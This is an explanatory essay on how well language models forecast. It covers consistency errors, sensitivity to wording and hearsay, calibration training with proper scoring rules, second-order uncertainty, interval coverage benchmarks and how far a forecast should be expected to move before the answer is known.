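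GPT-5.1 with search still gives inconsistent probabilities. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, its probabilities for an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%, typically missed that total by about 22 points. Its probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes typically missed it by about 47. These figures are the square roots of the average squared gaps (0.047 and 0.224), so a few large misses weigh heavily in them. Monotonicity errors, where probabilities that should only rise or only fall across a series of questions move the wrong way, were smaller, at about 2 points per step.

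Averaging ten independent runs should remove 90% of any purely random error. It removed 76% of the negation error, so about 85% of that error was random. For partitions it removed only 21%, so more than three quarters of the error was systematic. Averaging more runs will not stop a model from assigning too much or too little total probability to a list of candidates.

To repair the contradictions, Yuan and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.7 write a negation, a set of rival outcomes and a chain of broader and narrower events for each question, where suitable ones existed. GPT-5.1 forecast all of these separately. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised each one. Its training penalised inaccuracy, broken probability rules and distance from the original forecast about equally. The revised forecast is the model's token probability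 of "Yes", which can be used as a forecast here because the training scored it against real outcomes.

The table shows how this and several alternatives changed the scores on 1,587 later questions, relative to GPT-5.1's single runs. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition errors | Monotonicity errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
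| Reviser trained without the penalty for broken rules | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Reviser that sees no reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that obeys every rule | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reviser improves accuracy, but not by making forecasts more consistent. It was just as accurate without the penalty for breaking consistency rules, and it lost most of its gain when it couldn't read the reasoning. Its lead over a plain average of ten runs is also too small to rule out chance (p = 0.21). Forcing GPT-5.1 to obey every rule made its forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate.

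Making forecasts consistent may not make them more accurate. In the paper's example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The smallest change that makes these figures consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both figures improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first figure was right and the change makes it wrong. Testing models from 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, but a system that adjusted its forecasts to be consistent became no more accurate. Consistency tests are therefore a quick way to catch a bad forecaster, but passing them proves little, since anyone who answers 50% to every yes/no question passes the negation test.

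### Wording and the source of the evidence

Jhang's October 2026 study tested whether the same information moves a model's probability by the same amount when the wording changes. Each item gave a scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Half the prompts introduced the added sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and the other half with "Someone said that".

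With the first wording, all 15 model set-ups moved their probabilities in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. With the second, which presented the evidence as hearsay, 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but the models applied it unevenly. GPT-6.1 Sol barely discounted hearsay that made the statement more likely (+23 points instead of +26), but discounted it by about a third when it made the statement less likely (−16 instead of −25). For OLMo-2, a small open model, upward moves shrank from 14 points to 5, while downward moves stayed at 26.

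Moves in the wrong direction also became more common with hearsay, rising from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2. Jhang takes this as a sign that reported wording changes the direction of a model's response as well as its size. Random variation could explain part of the increase, because the same amount of noise pushes more answers in the wrong direction when the real movement is smaller.

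The answer format also matters. Asking for five weighted estimates reduces extreme figures, and it cut OLMo-2's average movement from 20 points to 6, but GPT-6.1 Sol's only from 25 to 23.

These are everyday scenes, and the annotators recorded only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, so nobody can say whether a shift of 25 points is too much or 16 too little. The closest test on real forecasts is EvolveCast (2025), which compared models with the Metaculus community before and after a news item. According to Jhang, it concluded that the models changed their forecasts too little.

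Yuan and colleagues provide a second test on real forecasts. A question and its negation require the same information, so a forecaster should score equally well on both. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, a gap larger than the gain from averaging ten runs.

### Round figures and run-to-run spread

Xiong and colleagues (2024), cited by Jhang, found that models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80 and 100%. Rounding to the nearest 5 hardly matters in the middle of the scale, because it moves a figure by at most 2.5 points and adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. It matters far more for rare events. If a model never goes below 5%, an event with a true chance of 0.5% looks ten times as likely as it is. This mistake barely changes the Brier score, but somebody pricing insurance on that figure would charge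 ten times too much.

The spread between runs is a bigger problem for ordinary questions. It can be estimated roughly from published scores, because a single run's expected Brier score exceeds that of a ten-run average by nine tenths of the variance between runs. GPT-5.1 with search scored 0.1517 on single runs and 0.1417 when ten runs were averaged. The variance is therefore about 0.011, so a typical run is about 10 percentage points from the model's own average. The same calculation for Bridgewater's earlier system gives about 7 points. An answer of 60% could easily have been 50% or 70% on another run.

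### A lean towards yes

Schoenegger and colleagues found this bias when they put 31 Metaculus questions to 12 language models for their 2024 paper, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. The outcomes split almost evenly between yes and no, but the models' average forecast was significantly above 50%. The team called this an acquiescence effect, a term survey researchers use for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

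The results of Dai and colleagues point the same way. Because 83% of their questions resolved no, always predicting no would have been right 83% of the time. Their seven models were right only 75% to 80% of the time, so most of the events they rated at 50% or more did not happen. Overconfidence would produce the same pattern, though, and the two faults are hard to tell apart when most answers are no.

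Negated questions can test whether a model leans towards yes in general. Such a lean would raise the probabilities of both an event and its negation, so the pair would add up to more than 100%. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the non-random part of GPT-5.1's negation error was about 8 percentage points per pair, so any overall lean can be at most about 4 points per question. The lean therefore looks small in a recent model with search, and the evidence for a larger one comes from older models or models without news.

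Where the bias exists, pushing figures away from 50% can't remove it. If the right figure is 45% and the model gives 55%, multiplying the log odds by √3 raises it to 59%. Removing the bias requires shifting every figure down.

### Rewarding honest figures

The best counterargument, from Wagner and Abend, is that better training can fix poor stated probabilities. A developer can reward the stated probability itself with a proper scoring rule.

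The earlier example of a 70% event showed that stating the true probability earns the best Brier score on average, and the same holds for any event. If the true chance is p and the model states r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p. The trainer doesn't need to know p, because even though each question has only a yes or no outcome, over thousands of questions the rewards favour a model whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

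Two open models were trained with rewards that include a proper scoring rule. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B from Qwen3-8B on Metaculus questions and about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, with rewards for accuracy and for a good Brier score. Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained Future-as-a-label-32B from Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated yes/no questions, with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome as the reward. Dai and colleagues compared both with their base models, on their main test set and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi.

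| Model | Brier, main set | ECE, main set | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |

On the main set, training roughly halved the calibration error of both models. OpenForecaster also improved on Kalshi, but by less. Future-as-a-label did worse on Kalshi than its base model, with calibration error more than 50% higher. One plausible reason is that it had learned how often its training questions resolved yes, which helped on the main set but not on Kalshi, where more than half of the questions were about finance. Future-as-a-label's discrimination on the main set rose only from 0.661 to 0.677, which suggests that most of its gain came from better-calibrated probabilities and little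 from getting better at predicting which events would happen.

Reinforcement learning can fail to correct a model's stated probabilities even with a perfect reward, because it rewards only what the model writes. Its push towards a given figure is proportional to how often the model tries that figure, so a model that writes 95% in 99 runs out of 100 gets almost no feedback about 60%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence that models state in their answers to maths problems. Before calibration training, fewer than 5% of the stated figures were below 50%, and the figures were high for wrong answers too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a Brier reward, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

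Their remedy is to first teach the model to use a wider range of figures. They sampled 50 answers to each problem and set each answer's target halfway between the problem's success rate and that answer's result. For a problem the model solves 60% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%, which still averages 60%. This improved both calibration and discrimination under all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. The method doesn't transfer directly to forecasting, because 50 forecasts of one event are all scored against the same outcome, which doesn't show how often such events happen.

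The reply is right about the goal, and training does improve the stated probabilities. But the evidence so far comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, tested without news. A reward that is optimal in theory also does not guarantee good probabilities on questions unlike those in training.

### What calibration implies for one answer

Suppose a model stated 70% for 100 past questions and 70 of the events happened. The model was perfectly calibrated on these questions, but the events may not each have had a 70% chance. If 50 had a 95% chance and the other 50 had a 45% chance, you would still expect about 70 to happen, and every stated probability would be off by 25 percentage points.

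If a new question resembles the old ones, 70% is still the right figure to bet on for someone who knows nothing else about it, but not for someone who has any information about which group it belongs to. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be inaccurate, as Ada was. In the World Cup test, Gemini had the lowest calibration error of the four agents for its favoured results but the worst Brier score.

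The new question may also come from a different population than the questions used to measure calibration. Future-as-a-label's calibration error was 0.046 on one set of questions and 0.159 on another, and a user with a single question can't tell which set it resembles. People also tend to consult a model about unusual events, or about cases where its figure differs from the market price, and a model that is calibrated over all questions can be badly calibrated on those. Checking this requires resolved questions of the same kind, answered by the same model under the same prompt.

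## What a single probability says and what it leaves out

Even if a model has passed those checks and is well calibrated on the right kind of question, its probability doesn't show how much it knows. Two well-calibrated forecasters can both give an event a 60% chance while knowing very different amounts about it. One has followed the subject for years and would hardly change the figure after reading another article. The other has read a single article and might move to 40% or 80% after the next one.

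For a yes/no event, an error bar based on variance adds nothing to the forecast, because the probability already determines the variance. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which at 60% is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Price forecasts are different, because two with the same average can have different widths. The 60% leaves out how firm the forecast is, meaning how far it would move if the forecaster learned more.

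### Two forecasters who both say 60%

Dan and Eva each estimate a 60% chance that the next trial of a certain type of drug will succeed. Dan knows of 5 past trials, of which 3 succeeded. Eva knows of 50, of which 30 succeeded. Both believe that such trials succeed at a fixed rate that nobody knows exactly. Each therefore has a distribution over that rate, a curve showing how plausible they find each value from 0 to 100%.

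The usual curve for this purpose is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, behave like counts of successes and failures. Its mean is α / (α + β) and its variance is αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). Dan's curve is Beta(3, 2) and Eva's is Beta(30, 20), so both means are 60%. Dan's variance is 0.04 and Eva's is 0.0047, so the true rate is typically about 20 points from 60% for Dan and 7 points for Eva. Each new success adds 1 to α, and each new failure adds 1 to β.

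| | Dan, Beta(3, 2) | Eva, Beta(30, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next trial succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| The same, after five more successes in a row | 80% | 64% |
| Variance of the number of successes in ten trials | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Chance that two or fewer of ten succeed | 9.5% | 2.0% |

The variance of the count is np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)Var(p), where n is the number of trials, p is the mean and Var(p) is the variance of the curve. The first part is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 for both forecasters. It comes from the luck of each separate trial and would be the whole variance if they knew the rate was exactly 60%. The second part exists because the ten trials share one unknown rate, so if the rate is lower than Dan thinks, it is lower for all ten. That adds 90 × 0.04 = 3.6 for Dan and only 0.4 for Eva.

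Researchers call these parts aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the forecaster's lack of knowledge. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. For a single trial, the two always add up to p(1 − p). Dan's 0.24 consists of 0.20 that is aleatoric on average and 0.04 that is epistemic, while Eva's consists of 0.235 and 0.005. The 60% determines the total but doesn't show how it is split.

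In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it, which grows as relevant evidence comes in, whichever way that evidence points. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later used the word resilience for a probability's stability under new information. Resilience is perhaps the easier of the two to apply to a question such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. That question has no repeated trials and so no obvious "true rate", but one can still ask how far a 60% forecast would shift after another day of research.

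### When only the mean matters

There is a good argument that none of this should affect a decision. Suppose an action is worth u if the event happens and v if it doesn't. Its expected value, pu + (1 − p)v, is linear in p, so its average over any distribution of p equals its value at the mean. Dan and Eva therefore get the same answer and should make the same choice. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because it affects u and v, not p. The expected Brier score of a 60% forecast is also the same for both of them.

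The argument is valid and covers a lot of ordinary use. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question, acts on the answer once and never faces a related question loses nothing by seeing only the mean. But the argument applies only to a single decision, made now, based on this forecast alone.

If a company has ten of these trials under way and goes bankrupt if two or fewer succeed, its risk of bankruptcy is almost five times higher under Dan's forecast than under Eva's. The chance of two or fewer successes is not linear in p, so the mean alone doesn't determine it. The mean is also not enough for a fund that uses one model's figures on fifty questions about the same election, because a mistaken view of the electorate would make many of those figures wrong together.

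The value of waiting also depends on how firmly a forecaster holds a probability. Suppose a contract costs $700 and pays $1,000 if a later trial succeeds. At 60%, neither Dan nor Eva would buy it. If they can watch five other trials first, Dan puts the chance that all five succeed at one in six. That would raise his probability to 80% and make the contract worth $800 to him. Four successes would raise it only to 70%, where he breaks even. Waiting is therefore worth about $17 to Dan, but nothing to Eva, because even five successes would raise her probability only to 64%.

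Firmness also matters when combining forecasts. Finn has seen 20 other trials, of which 4 succeeded, and says 20%. Averaging that with Dan's 60% or Eva's 60% gives 40% either way. Pooling the trials instead gives 7 successes in 25, or 28%, with Dan, and 34 in 70, or 49%, with Eva. A second-order model that receives only "60%" and "20%" from two language models can't distinguish these cases.

### One outcome cannot reveal the spread

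Outcomes contain almost no information about the spread, so training a model to report it by scoring its reports against what happened, as with ordinary probabilities, is unlikely to work well.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what a single probability can hide with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. If each scan gets only one verdict, the record is half yes and half no in both cases, and the model is perfectly calibrated.

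Two independent verdicts on each scan would separate the cases. Two doctors would agree about half the time if the scans are ambiguous, and always if they are clear. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) shows more generally that a model calibrated at predicting pairs of independent outcomes also gives the correct spread of the underlying probability. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the method fails for outcomes that happen only once, such as what becomes of a patient. Most forecasting questions are of this kind, because a question about a particular date, such as 1 May 2026, has only one outcome.

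The method should work for questions that come in families. Dan's probability that two given trials both succeed is 0.36 + 0.04 = 40%, and Eva's is 36.5%. A joint question like this has a yes/no answer, so a proper scoring rule can reward accurate forecasts of it, and the excess over 36% is exactly the variance of the curve. The method works only if the events share a rate and are otherwise independent, which is hard to establish for political questions.

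In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether, for single events, any loss function could reward honest reports of a distribution over the probability, as the Brier score does for a single probability. They concluded that none could. Their proof covers two broad classes of loss function, including those proposed in earlier papers, but they say it doesn't completely exclude an exception.

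No loss that depends only on the reported distribution and the outcome can make Beta(3, 2) the single best report for Dan and Beta(30, 20) the single best report for Eva. Under any such loss L, a forecaster whose own distribution has mean m expects to lose m × L(report, yes) + (1 − m) × L(report, no). The forecaster's beliefs enter this expression only through m. Dan and Eva have the same m, so whichever report is best for Dan is also best for Eva.

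One common type of loss draws a probability from the reported distribution, scores it with the Brier score, and averages over many draws. The result equals the Brier score of the mean plus the variance of the distribution. Dan can expect to lose 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 if he reports his real curve but only 0.24 if he pretends to be certain that the rate is 60%, so he does better by hiding his doubt.

To prevent this, developers add a penalty for distributions that are too narrow. The strength of the penalty then determines the width, and a strong enough penalty would make Eva exaggerate her doubt. Scoring only the mean removes the incentive to lie, but it gives Dan the same score for every distribution with a mean of 60%, so he has no incentive to report his true distribution either.

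Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the report, which is a distribution over probabilities, and the yes-or-no outcome it is scored against. Judging the report properly would require observing probabilities, which nobody can do. They conclude that learning such a distribution has to start from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, and that the prior will influence how uncertain the result looks. For a language model, this means that training on outcomes can improve its 60% estimate but can't by itself teach it whether to describe that estimate as firm.

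### Asking for a range

Another approach is to ask the model for a range. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, prompt it for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. They build on the theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out at length in 1991. In that theory, a forecaster may hold a range of 45% to 75% without picking a figure inside it. Such a forecaster would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for less than 45 cents, sell one for more than 75 cents and refuse to trade in between.

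The width of the range, here 30 points, measures second-order uncertainty. It distinguishes not knowing the odds from knowing that they are even. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can give a range of 50% to 50%, while someone who has never heard of either team in a match might give 20% to 80%.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle that let them control both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini had to infer from a list of examples a hidden rule for scrambling words. The researchers also changed random letters to lower case, which no amount of knowledge could predict. With 80 examples, raising the share of lower-case letters from 0 to 50% increased the uncertainty implied by the model's plain confidence figure, as it should, while the width of the range stayed roughly constant. When they held the share at 25% and added examples, the width fell along with the model's error rate, but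 the uncertainty implied by the plain confidence figure stayed high.

This is encouraging, because the range changed with knowledge but not with noise. The results on real questions are weaker. On three sets of question-answering tasks, using the range's width to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers from its wrong ones gave an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 higher than using its plain confidence. For GPT-5, the difference was close to zero, from −0.004 to +0.013. Each test used 200 questions, repeated five times.

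All of those questions already had answers, so none was a forecast. A model also writes its range as text, so the range can cluster on round figures just as stated probabilities do. One outcome gives information only about the mean, so a record of resolved events would give no direct way to tell whether 45% to 75% was a better range than 55% to 65%.

### Learning the spread from human forecasters

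The calibrator built by Dai and colleagues, a small language model with about one billion parameters, gets its information about the spread from people. It reads a question and another model's stated probability, then outputs a distribution over the probability. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures epistemic uncertainty. The distribution is a weighted mixture of five Beta curves, because a single Beta curve can't represent split opinion, with some people near 20% and others near 90%.

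Training uses two signals, the question's outcome and a histogram of human forecasts for the same question. If the calibrator outputs a Beta curve, the probability it gives to a yes is the mean, α / (α + β), so Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) score the same on any outcome. Training also rewards the calibrator for matching the shape of the histogram.

Dai and colleagues first checked the reasoning on 30,000 artificial questions of three kinds, whose true distributions they knew. They trained a small network on one outcome per question, then trained it again with 1,000 simulated human forecasts added for each question.

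| Kind of question | True distribution | Learned from outcomes alone | Learned from outcomes and simulated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | Beta(50, 10) | Beta(1.4, 0.4) | Beta(44.8, 9.1) |
| Toss-up | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(0.6, 0.8) | Beta(4.5, 5.0) |
| Likely no | Beta(10, 50) | Beta(0.2, 1.2) | Beta(6.7, 33.5) |

Trained on outcomes alone, the network learned roughly the right means (78%, 43% and 14%, where the truth was 83%, 50% and 17%), but its widths were badly wrong. For the likely-yes questions, its curve was as wide as if it were based on about two cases, while the true curve was as narrow as if it were based on sixty. Adding the simulated forecasts mostly corrected the widths. But the experiment assumes that people draw their forecasts directly from the true distribution, which is in doubt for real people.

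The real data comprised 11,355 resolved questions, 4,229 from Metaculus and 7,126 from Polymarket. Dai and colleagues split them by date to prevent leakage. They trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, tuned the settings on 1,917 that resolved between April and July, and tested on the 1,614 later ones. Seven models' stated probabilities had proved overconfident on those same test questions.

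The learned spread only partly carried over to the test questions. The team measured the mismatch between the calibrator's distributions and the human histograms with a statistic that is 0 when the two are identical. For forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, adding the human signal to training reduced the mismatch from 9.0 to 8.8, which is within the variation between training runs. For six weaker models, the mismatch fell by 15 to 21%, from 11–12 to 9–10.

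To find out whether the spread was useful, Dai and colleagues compared three measures of uncertainty:

- the model's own confidence in its forecast, which it reported after answering;
- the variance of its forecasts over repeated runs;
- the variance of the calibrator's distribution.

They ranked the test questions by each measure and plotted the Brier score along the ranking, averaged over 300 questions at a time. A good measure would have low errors at the confident end and high errors at the uncertain end. Reported confidence gave a noisy line that bore little relation to the errors. Variance between runs did better, but among the more uncertain questions it no longer distinguished those with low errors from those with high errors. For every model, the error rose with the calibrator's variance throughout the ranking, much as it did with the spread of the human forecasts. The paper shows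 this only in a plot and doesn't give a number for how much better one measure is than another.

### Whose uncertainty it is

The calibrator may have learned about something other than the model's uncertainty. On Metaculus, the histogram shows how far people disagree, which is related to how much anyone knows but isn't a reliable measure of it. Forecasters who have all read the same thin news report may agree closely, and experts with plenty of evidence may still differ over how to weigh it.

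On Polymarket, which supplied 58% of the training questions, the histogram shows where the price went between the opening and the close. Price movement is related to how firm a forecast is on a given day, but it is not the same thing. The training data would mark a market that stays at 60% for a month because nothing happens as firm, and one that climbs from 20% to 95% as news arrives as uncertain. Yet on the day the second market passed 60%, its traders may have known just as much as the traders in the first.

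Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the variance is the calibrator's own estimate, not the input model's confidence, which the calibrator can't see. If one language model finds a decisive court document, another guesses, and both write 90%, the calibrator receives the same input and returns the same spread. They justify training the calibrator on the crowd's forecasts by citing the crowd's accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions against an average of 0.196 for the models. Some of that lead probably comes from prices set shortly before the close, when the answer was often nearly known. In any case, accuracy is a reason to trust the crowd's average, but it is little evidence that the crowd's spread measures firmness.

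The test doesn't compare how well the spread and the forecast itself predict errors. The best reply is that a signal that predicts errors helps users decide how far to trust a figure, whoever's uncertainty it reflects, but this isn't convincing without evidence that the spread does better.

A calibrated forecast of m has an expected Brier score of m(1 − m), so calibrated forecasts near 50% have larger expected errors than those near 0 or 100%. The variance of a Beta curve with mean m is m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1), which shrinks towards the ends of the scale in the same way. For example, Beta(5, 45) at 10% and Beta(25, 25) at 50% both rest on 50 cases' worth of evidence, but the second has 2.8 times the variance and 2.8 times the expected Brier score. Ranking questions by variance therefore partly ranks them by distance from 50%, which is already clear from the forecast itself. This matters more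 here because most of the test questions resolved no, so a calibrator that has learned to put most of them near 0 will look good on this plot.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases where it reports a given distribution, the event happens as often as the distribution's mean implies. For such a model, a theorem shows that the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. If Dan and Eva each make many 60% forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, 60% of the events happen for both, and they get the same average Brier score.

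If the calibrator's variance predicts errors among forecasts with the same mean, some of those means are wrong. For example, events forecast at 80% with a wide spread might happen only 65% of the time. Their forecasts should then be changed to 65%, after which the spread would provide no further information about each event.

A fairer test would use the cases where Dan and Eva differ. If the calibrator's spread measures firmness, forecasts with a wide spread should change more when relevant news arrives, and they should more often be wrong together on groups of related questions. Dai and colleagues tested neither of these effects.

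## Volatility that a yes/no probability does not show

A distribution over the probability describes how firm a 60% forecast is. Volatility, by contrast, can mean either the spread of a quantity, such as how far a share price may end up from its expected value, or the movement of a forecast, which is how much the 60% will change on its way to 0 or 100% as news arrives. Run-to-run spread is neither, because it appears even when nothing in the world has changed between repeats of the same prompt.

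### The same 60% and opposite decisions

Suppose two assets each have a 60% chance of rising tomorrow. Asset A will either gain 1% or lose 1%, so its average return is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2%. Asset B will either gain 1% or lose 3%, so its average return is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6%. A buyer should want A and avoid B, but the correct answer to "Will it rise?" is 60% for both.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of passing any one threshold depends on both the mean and the spread. Suppose a price follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and has a 16% chance of ending above 110. In a normal distribution, 16% of outcomes lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the mean could be 100 with a standard deviation of 10, or 80 with a standard deviation of 30. The chance of ending above 130 is 0.1% in the first case and 5% in the second.

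A second threshold determines both the mean and the standard deviation if prices follow a bell curve. If the price has a 16% chance of ending above 110 and a 50% chance of ending above 100, the mean must be 100 and the standard deviation must be 10. The 50% figure alone would fit any standard deviation, and the 16% figure alone would fit any mean below 110. Real prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so it also helps to ask about a third or fourth threshold far from the middle.

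Prediction markets already provide forecasts of this kind. Kalshi lists contracts on inflation, and *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) uses them to recover a whole probability distribution for inflation before each official release. The distribution can be used to tell whether a piece of news changed the inflation rate that traders expected, the spread around it, or the probability of very high inflation. The price of a single contract would not separate these changes.

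### Asking for quantiles and scoring them

Thresholds work well for someone who knows roughly what the quantity will be. Otherwise it is easier to fix the probabilities and ask for the values, such as the prices that the asset has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of ending below. These values are called quantiles, and the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles is a 90% interval.

The usual score for a quantile is the pinball loss. For a 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short. If the forecast is 110, an outcome of 120 gives a loss of 9 and an outcome of 100 gives a loss of 1. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit if the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of being above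 the forecast, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the 90% quantile they believe.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes it as the quantile loss integrated across the distribution, which rewards both calibration and narrow forecasts. Equivalently, it is the Brier score for the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below a given value, integrated over all possible values.

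Suppose a price's true distribution has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who reports that distribution can expect a CRPS of 5.6 (lower is better). One who reports the right mean but a standard deviation of 2 can expect 7.0, and one who reports the right mean but a standard deviation of 30 can expect 8.3. Scoring against outcomes can therefore reward an honest spread for a price, unlike for the probability of a single event, because where the price lands gives some information about how widely it could have varied.

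The standard measure for a single interval is the Winkler score, where lower is better. It equals the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. If the outcome is 115, an interval from 90 to 110 scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, and an interval from 80 to 120 scores 40. If the outcome is 105, the narrower interval is better, with a score of 20 instead of 40.

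### Language models' intervals are too narrow

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the world's silver supply deficit in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. Each model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles, then gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 90% of the outcomes would fall inside them.

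| Model | Share of outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The best model, Gemini, missed twice as often as it should have, and the worst, DeepSeek, almost four times as often. If the models' errors followed a bell curve centred on the middle of each interval, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 30% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's almost 90% wider. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since then may come closer to 90%.

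Coverage was worst for large numbers. When the true answer was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time, but when it was above 100,000, most fell below 65% and several below 50%. Coverage also fell further short of the stated level when Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 95% intervals instead of 80% or 90% ones. That is a problem for anyone using the intervals to prepare for extreme outcomes.

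Coverage also depends on the prompt. When the prompt left out the 90% target and let the model choose its own range, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a plausible range" can therefore expect an even narrower range than if they had asked for a 90% interval.

The models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where their estimates were further off, but the intervals were still too narrow for the size of the errors.

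Some of the benchmark's questions seem too easy to count as forecasts, because a model could look up the answers. Of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print, one asks how much climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide by 2035, a figure they settled in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025. If such questions are common, the models' coverage on real forecasts is probably lower than the table shows.

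### How far a forecast should move before the answer is known

The other kind of volatility is movement in the forecast itself. A coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Somebody who says 60% today but expects to say 70% tomorrow already has a reason to say 70% now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

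This property determines how much a forecast should move in total. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, which is still unknown, and write E for an average over what might happen. The expected squared movement is

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²,

because E[q] = p. When we add up these terms for every day until the question resolves, each day's square cancels against the next day's, and only the last and the first remain. The last figure is either 0 or 1, and both equal their own squares, so its expected square is just its expected value, which is p. The expected total is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

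*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two coin tosses. The chance that both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0 and stays there, for a squared movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, so the squared movements add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

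A 50% forecast should therefore have an expected total squared movement of 0.25, and a 60% forecast 0.24, whatever the question is about. The forecast for any single question may move much more or much less.

### The total is fixed but the timing is not

Take three questions that all stand at 50% today:

- A court will announce its ruling on day 100, and nothing will leak out before then.
- A campaign turns on many small pieces of news. Each day the forecast moves up or down by 5 points with equal chance, until it reaches 0 or 100%. This takes 100 days on average.
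- A candidate will win on day 100 unless they make a serious gaffe first, and the risk of one is about 0.7% a day. This version is adapted from Augenblick and Rabin.

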